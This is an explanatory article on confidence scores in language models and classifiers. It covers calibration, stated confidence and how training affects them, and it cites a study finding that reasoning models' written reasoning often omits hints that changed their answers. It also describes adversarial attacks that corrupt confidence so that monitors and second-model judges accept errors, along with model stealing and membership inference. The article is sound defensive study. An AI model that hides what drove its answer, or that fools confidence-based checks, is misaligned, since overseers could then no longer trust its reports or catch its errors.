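Developers increasingly use language models as classifiers, for instance to moderate comments or sort customer questions. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. This allows several confidence scores:

| Score | How the system obtains it | What it measures |
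|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the label, such as "positive" | How strongly the model favours that label as its next output |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or a word such as "high" | Which description of its confidence the model generates |
| Self-evaluation | Ask "Is this answer correct?" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | How strongly the model favours "Yes" when judging a finished answer |

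None of these is necessarily the probability that the model is right. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats stated confidence as a model's description of its own expected performance, and notes that checking it requires correct answers from outside the model.

Token probabilities need to be normalised over the valid labels. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.02, and spreads the rest over words that are not valid labels. The raw confidence in "yes" is 0.30, but the normalised confidence is 0.30/0.32, or 0.94. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that normalisation raised the AUROC for detecting Gemma-3-4B's errors on a set of yes-or-no questions from 0.457, worse than chance, to 0.788.

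### Good error detection with poor calibration

Xie and colleagues tested five models on seven tasks, taking confidence scores from normalised token probabilities on four classification tasks and from self-evaluation on three tasks with free-form answers. Average AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, so the scores were useful for finding errors. But they were poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 to 0.256. The scores tended to be close to 0 or 1.

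Good calibration for one of a model's scores does not guarantee good calibration for another. GLM-4-9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the classification tasks but between 0.137 and 0.315 with self-evaluation, although the comparison is not exact because the tasks also differed.

The researchers then further trained one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

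| Further training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues argue that supervised training matches a model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, while GRPO and DPO keep shifting probability towards whatever does slightly better, until nearly all of it is there. The result for supervised training supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, since both GRPO and DPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers attribute the drop to higher accuracy. The original model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment had no baseline without it.

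A retrieval test shows how scores near 0 and 1 limit a downstream component. The system looked up documents only if the model's confidence in its first answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the developer could choose almost any balance between fewer lookups and higher accuracy. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from always doing so. The main benefit of fine-tuning was this finer control, since the accuracy gains were similar, at 8.3 and 7.9 percentage points, when both models used lookups for about a fifth of the questions.

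### Stated scores take only a few values

Stated confidence has a cruder version of the same problem. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. On three other datasets, it used 11 or 12 different values.

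With so few values, a developer has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of predictions and gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To reach 98%, the developer had to move to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

The gaps can also distort comparisons between methods. Some researchers join the available points on an accuracy-rejection curve with straight lines, as if a developer could choose any threshold in between. Measured that way, asking the model four times and counting how often it gave the same label ranked first of five methods. It ranked last when Merdjanovska and colleagues joined the points with steps instead, which count only the thresholds that exist.

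Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95", the system also reads how likely every other digit was in each position, and computes

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_{\text{tens}}(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_{\text{units}}(d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The score is then 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of predictions. The method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

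Finer scores did not make the confidence more accurate, though. Across the four datasets, ECE was 0.235 with the plain stated numbers and 0.234 with the weighted digits. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in models that solve mathematics problems. Replacing the stated number with an average over its digits raised one model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 but only lowered its ECE from 0.199 to 0.192.

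Fan and colleagues therefore stopped asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Their method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and computes the confidence score as a softmax over their two logits. Training adjusts this score directly towards a target that combines whether the answer was right with how often the model solves that problem. The scores gave 372 usable thresholds in mathematics and 932 in programming, compared with 10 to 22 for models that were trained in other ways and stated their confidence as text. Among the more confident half of CREDO's mathematics answers, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.8% for the best of those models.

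### Overconfidence after confidence training

Several methods use reinforcement learning to make stated confidence more accurate. A typical reward, from a method called RLCR, is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is 0.4, the best possible confidence is 0.4. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why a model may never learn to state it. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the outputs that the model tries, and all three models they examined put fewer than 5% of their answers below 0.5 before training. Suppose a model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.4 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.4 is then about 25 times weaker than if it stated each half the time.

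After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B was still badly overconfident on some other subjects. On NQOpen, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was right 23% of the time, but its average confidence was 52.4 percentage points higher. The problem existed before training, and RLCR reduced it, lowering the Brier score on the same questions from 0.66 to 0.44. On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, the trained model was underconfident.

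Wang and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that would guarantee an error rate of at most 20% on unfamiliar subjects. Because of the remaining overconfidence, no threshold qualified for any of the five training methods they tested, so the system would have had to withhold every answer.

A supervised stage added before reinforcement learning trains the model on its own earlier answers, paired with confidence values spread evenly over the whole range. On unfamiliar subjects, this stage lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) after RLCR from 31.2% to 18.2%, and the system could then answer about 20% of questions under the same guarantee. On NQOpen, the ECE was still 30.9%.

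Asking for "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a two-decimal probability improved RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 32.8% to 24.1% but worsened its AUROC from 68.7% to 64.2%. Calibration may have improved because the researchers counted "high" as 0.75, so the model could not give a wrong answer a confidence of 0.95.

Some newer models return probabilities for a list of possible answers without writing any text, so software can use the probabilities directly. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) applied five reinforcement-learning methods to such a model. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and four of the five methods made calibration worse on images and video. A supervised method worked better, which groups predictions by confidence and trains the model to move each score towards its group's accuracy. For example, if 15 of 20 predictions with scores between 0.8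 and 0.9 are right, all 20 get a target of 0.75. This method reduced ECE from 0.060 to 0.030 on images and from 0.077 to 0.052 on video.

### What a written rationale adds to a score

A written rationale might explain why a label is doubtful, which a confidence of 0.6 does not. For example, a model might write, "The shape on the left could be an animal or a shadow, because of the glare." This gives an alternative label and a cause of doubt that radar could resolve. But a controller cannot act on free text, so either a second model has to interpret the text, and may misread it, or the first model has to fill in fixed fields, such as the most likely alternative. A classifier's class probabilities already include that alternative and its probability.

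Fan and colleagues' experiments give indirect evidence on whether the text matters. Their model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving the score. When they trained a version without this analysis, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.3% to 70.9% and AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.902, but ECE barely changed (0.094 against 0.096). Writing the analysis during training seems to have improved the answers more than the score's calibration. The comparison used one training run and did not test whether the analysis was faithful.

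Tests of faithfulness have been discouraging. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. These rates may differ for newer models. A rationale that leaves out the deciding factor is a poor basis for judging whether to trust the answer.

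An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the system can check its claims. If the rationale for "clear road" includes "no radar echo within 30 metres", the controller can check this against the radar and brake if it is false, whether or not the claim influenced the label. A faithful rationale may give the controller nothing to act on. For example, "the dark fence posts raised the score for cow" does not help a car decide whether to brake, although it would help an engineer choose new training images.

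## Attacks on confidence scores and the cost of revealing them

A confidence score can rank ordinary errors well because most of them come from ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs. But an attacker can search for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, such as a slightly altered photograph of a cow that it labels "not cow" at 0.99. A confidence threshold can catch an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, but not one that continues until the score is high. A test on ordinary photographs does not measure how easily an attacker can find these high-confidence errors.

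### Changing the confidence but not the label

An attacker can also corrupt confidence scores without causing new errors. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images so that confidence fell on correct predictions and rose on wrong ones. Every predicted label stayed the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing. The alterations can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they don't have to change the predicted class.

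In the strongest test, the attacker had full access to EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, and changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range. Almost all of the network's most confident 20% of predictions were then wrong. That is close to the worst possible result, since the network misclassified only 22.3% of the images in total.

The attack also worked without access to the network, by using other networks as stand-ins. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) for alterations of the same maximum size:

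| Target | Stand-ins | AURC before | AURC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | ResNet-50 networks | 0.069 | 0.185 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 networks | 0.070 | 0.437 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | Other designs | 0.064 | 0.182 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | ResNet-50 networks | 0.064 | 0.279 |

The ensemble resisted better than a single ResNet-50, but its AURC still more than quadrupled when the stand-ins had the same design.

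The attacker needs to know which predictions are right in order to choose whether to raise or lower each confidence score. They can make a good guess using another accurate model. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers don't need this information. In their example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender can raise its model's confidence in every "approve" prediction.

Other kinds of score are vulnerable too. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) manipulated the uncertainty of a small Bayesian network, and accuracy then dropped sharply at every confidence threshold. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven scores on four models that answer questions about images. The scores included token probabilities and estimates from small networks that read the model's internal features.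 The attack had to leave every word of the answer unchanged.

Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Afterwards the median was at most 0.09 in all 12 combinations, so wrong answers nearly always ranked above right ones. This attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker who had to guess which were right from the model's original confidence still pushed AUROC below chance, to between 0.26 and 0.46, on the two scores tested that way.

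Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained scores to resist the attack, but this made the scores less informative on ordinary images. In one combination, the strongest version raised AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered it on ordinary images from 0.865 to 0.629.

The attacker needs the answering model's weights and control of the image, and the attack does not transfer between models, so it mainly threatens systems built on models that anyone can download. Heavy JPEG compression narrowed the range over which the attacker could move the score by a quarter to two thirds.

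### False acceptances

Suppose a system labels 1,000 images, gets 900 right and accepts the 800 most confident predictions, of which 10 are wrong. An attacker raises the confidence of all 100 wrong predictions above the threshold and lowers the confidence of 90 accepted correct predictions below it. The system still accepts 800 predictions and its accuracy is still 90%, but the error rate among accepted predictions has risen from 1.25% to 12.5%. The operator would have to check the labels of accepted predictions to notice the change.

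Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which predictions to withhold, and made one version accept nearly all of its errors. Before the attack, it accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, with an error rate of 0.67% among them. The attack raised that rate to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all the images, so accepting every error would have produced a rate of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%.

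A system can do worse with a manipulated confidence score than with none. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on ordinary images. An attack designed for a different score, the token probability, still made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, whereas accepting everything would have given 50%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, the researchers found that accepting every answer was more accurate than using the score in 8 of the 12 combinations under the same attack, and in all 12 under an attack aimed at the system's own score.

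They also tried having a second, independently trained model judge the answers. Its average AUROC depended on what the attacker could reach:

| Attacker's access to the second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack aimed at the first model | 0.571 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

The second model was a weak judge even before it was attacked. Still, an attacker who could read its scores did more damage than one who saw only its decisions. This is a reason to keep scores private when they are used to protect a system.

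### Floods of needless fallbacks

If an attacker lowers the confidence of correct predictions, the system takes no wrong action on those predictions but keeps handing over to its fallback. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a similar problem in systems that hand over whenever they cannot prove that a small change to the input would leave the label unchanged. If a is the share of inputs handed over, the average cost is

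$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

One example is an app store that sends doubtful apps to human reviewers. If an automatic check costs 1 cent and a review costs $20, the average cost per app is 21 cents when reviewers see 1% of apps and $19.01 when they see 95%. The store would run out of reviewers long before they saw 95% of apps. In the experiments, adding 1% malicious examples to the training data reduced the share of predictions that passed the check by up to 95 percentage points, but only on inputs with a hidden trigger.

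An attack that causes many abstentions is easier to notice than one that causes false acceptances. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan industrial maintenance, abstained on 96.1% of queries under one attack. The agent did nothing wrong, but staff had to handle the extra work. Such a high rate across a whole fleet is evidence of an attack. Lowering the threshold to clear the backlog would be risky because it would also let more errors through.

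### Limits that hold under attack

Attacks can also ruin calibration. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, raised an ImageNet network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any predicted label. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, limited the worst ECE at the same attack strength to 13.54%, but raised the ECE without an attack to 9.03%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 20.69% before any attack, higher than the ordinary network's 18.79% under the worst attack.

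Emde and colleagues therefore looked for limits on the damage. Existing methods can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that no alteration up to a given size will change an image's label or move its confidence outside a range from l to u. The Brier score is worst when every right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

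Suppose an attack can lower the confidence of a correct prediction from 0.90 to as low as 0.80, and raise the confidence of a wrong one from 0.60 to as high as 0.75. The average Brier score of the two predictions is 0.185 without the attack and at most 0.301 with it.

The worst ECE is harder to find because an attack can move predictions between bins. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically and may miss the maximum, so their figures may be too low. On CIFAR-10, they found a worst ECE of about 10% for alterations equivalent to changing every colour value by a quarter of one of its 256 levels. At 4.6 levels it was 47%, even with training designed to reduce it, and a limit that loose is of little use to a controller.

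### What published scores reveal

When an online service returns confidence scores to customers, who can send it any inputs they like, the scores reveal information about the model and its training data. In contrast, the scores a car's classifier sends to its brake controller can stay inside the car.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models that they had set up in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Logistic regression shows why scores help. With two classes, the probability p that it gives an input x satisfies

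$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

so each score provides an equation for the unknown weights w and constant b. A label reveals only whether the right-hand side is positive. On Amazon's service, 650 queries costing 7 cents were enough to copy a digit classifier so closely that the copy agreed with the original on every test input. A copy lets someone avoid the service's fees or study how to evade a spam filter.

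Scores can also reveal whose records a model learned from, because models are often more confident on their training examples. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals that the person had cancer. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise the difference. The table shows how often it was right about whether a record had been in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time:

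| What the service returns | Shopping records | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Probabilities to three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| Probabilities to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

These models had 100 classes and were far from accurate on new records. On a two-class income model that did almost equally well on old and new records, the attack was no better than guessing.

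### Hiding or rounding the scores

Rounding to three decimals made no difference in the table, and hiding the scores altogether still left the attack better than chance. Labels leak because a model is right more often on its training data. Someone who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the label is right will succeed at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

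if half the records were. With accuracies of 100% and 66%, the guess is right for all of the training records and 34% of the others, which is 67% overall.

An attacker who can't see confidence scores can still learn about them by sending more queries. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) measured how much they could alter an input before its label changed, and used that in place of the hidden score. Their attacks did about as well as those that use scores. But *OSLO* (2024) notes that such attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify training records without many false alarms, so hiding scores still makes an attack harder.

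Hiding confidence scores makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when they had only labels. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more effective than using labels alone. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes copying models from labels alone with a limited number of queries. Changing 10% of the labels at random makes copying harder, but it also gives honest customers wrong answers.

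Rounding also makes confidence scores less useful to honest customers. Rounded to one decimal, 0.96 and 0.999 both become 1.0, so a customer can no longer set a threshold of 0.99. Yet rounding made the attack on the shopping records only three percentage points less accurate. Reducing overfitting worked better. When Shokri and colleagues penalised large weights during training, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 77% and the model's own accuracy rose from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53% but lowered the model's to 63%.

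Prediction sets can leak private information too. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites experiments in which attackers identified training records more often when they could see the sets. Adding random noise can protect the records used to calibrate the sets, but the sets must then be larger to keep the same coverage, so they overstate the model's uncertainty.

### Operators who feign uncertainty

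The operator of a classifier may also have a reason to distort its scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender deliberately lowers its model's confidence on these applicants, then sends them to a review so slow or demanding that many give up. Regulators see few refusals and a system that appears cautious.

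The researchers showed this is feasible by retraining a credit model to be less confident about people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. This group made up 2.2% of the data. The model's accuracy on the group barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the manipulation.

A calibration audit can detect the attack, because the model is now right far more often than its confidence implies. Overall ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029 because the group is small, but the gap in the affected confidence bin was 0.114. Rabanser and colleagues therefore check each bin separately. They combine this check with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model.

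The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the credit model and an estimated 333 seconds per record for a model that processes photographs of faces. For 1,000 test records, that comes to 7 minutes for the credit model and almost four days for the face model. The audit also needs enough records from the affected group, and the auditor may not know in advance which group that is.

Some networks are underconfident without anyone intending it, so failing the audit does not prove dishonesty. Language models can also withhold answers they could give. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that had chosen "Unknown" were right about 66% of the time once that option was removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

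Passing does not prove fairness either. A lender could leave a group out of the training data, so that the model really is unsure about that group's members and its low confidence is well calibrated. The lender could also leave the confidence scores unaltered but set a stricter threshold for that group. An auditor could detect both by comparing how often the lender sends each group to review.
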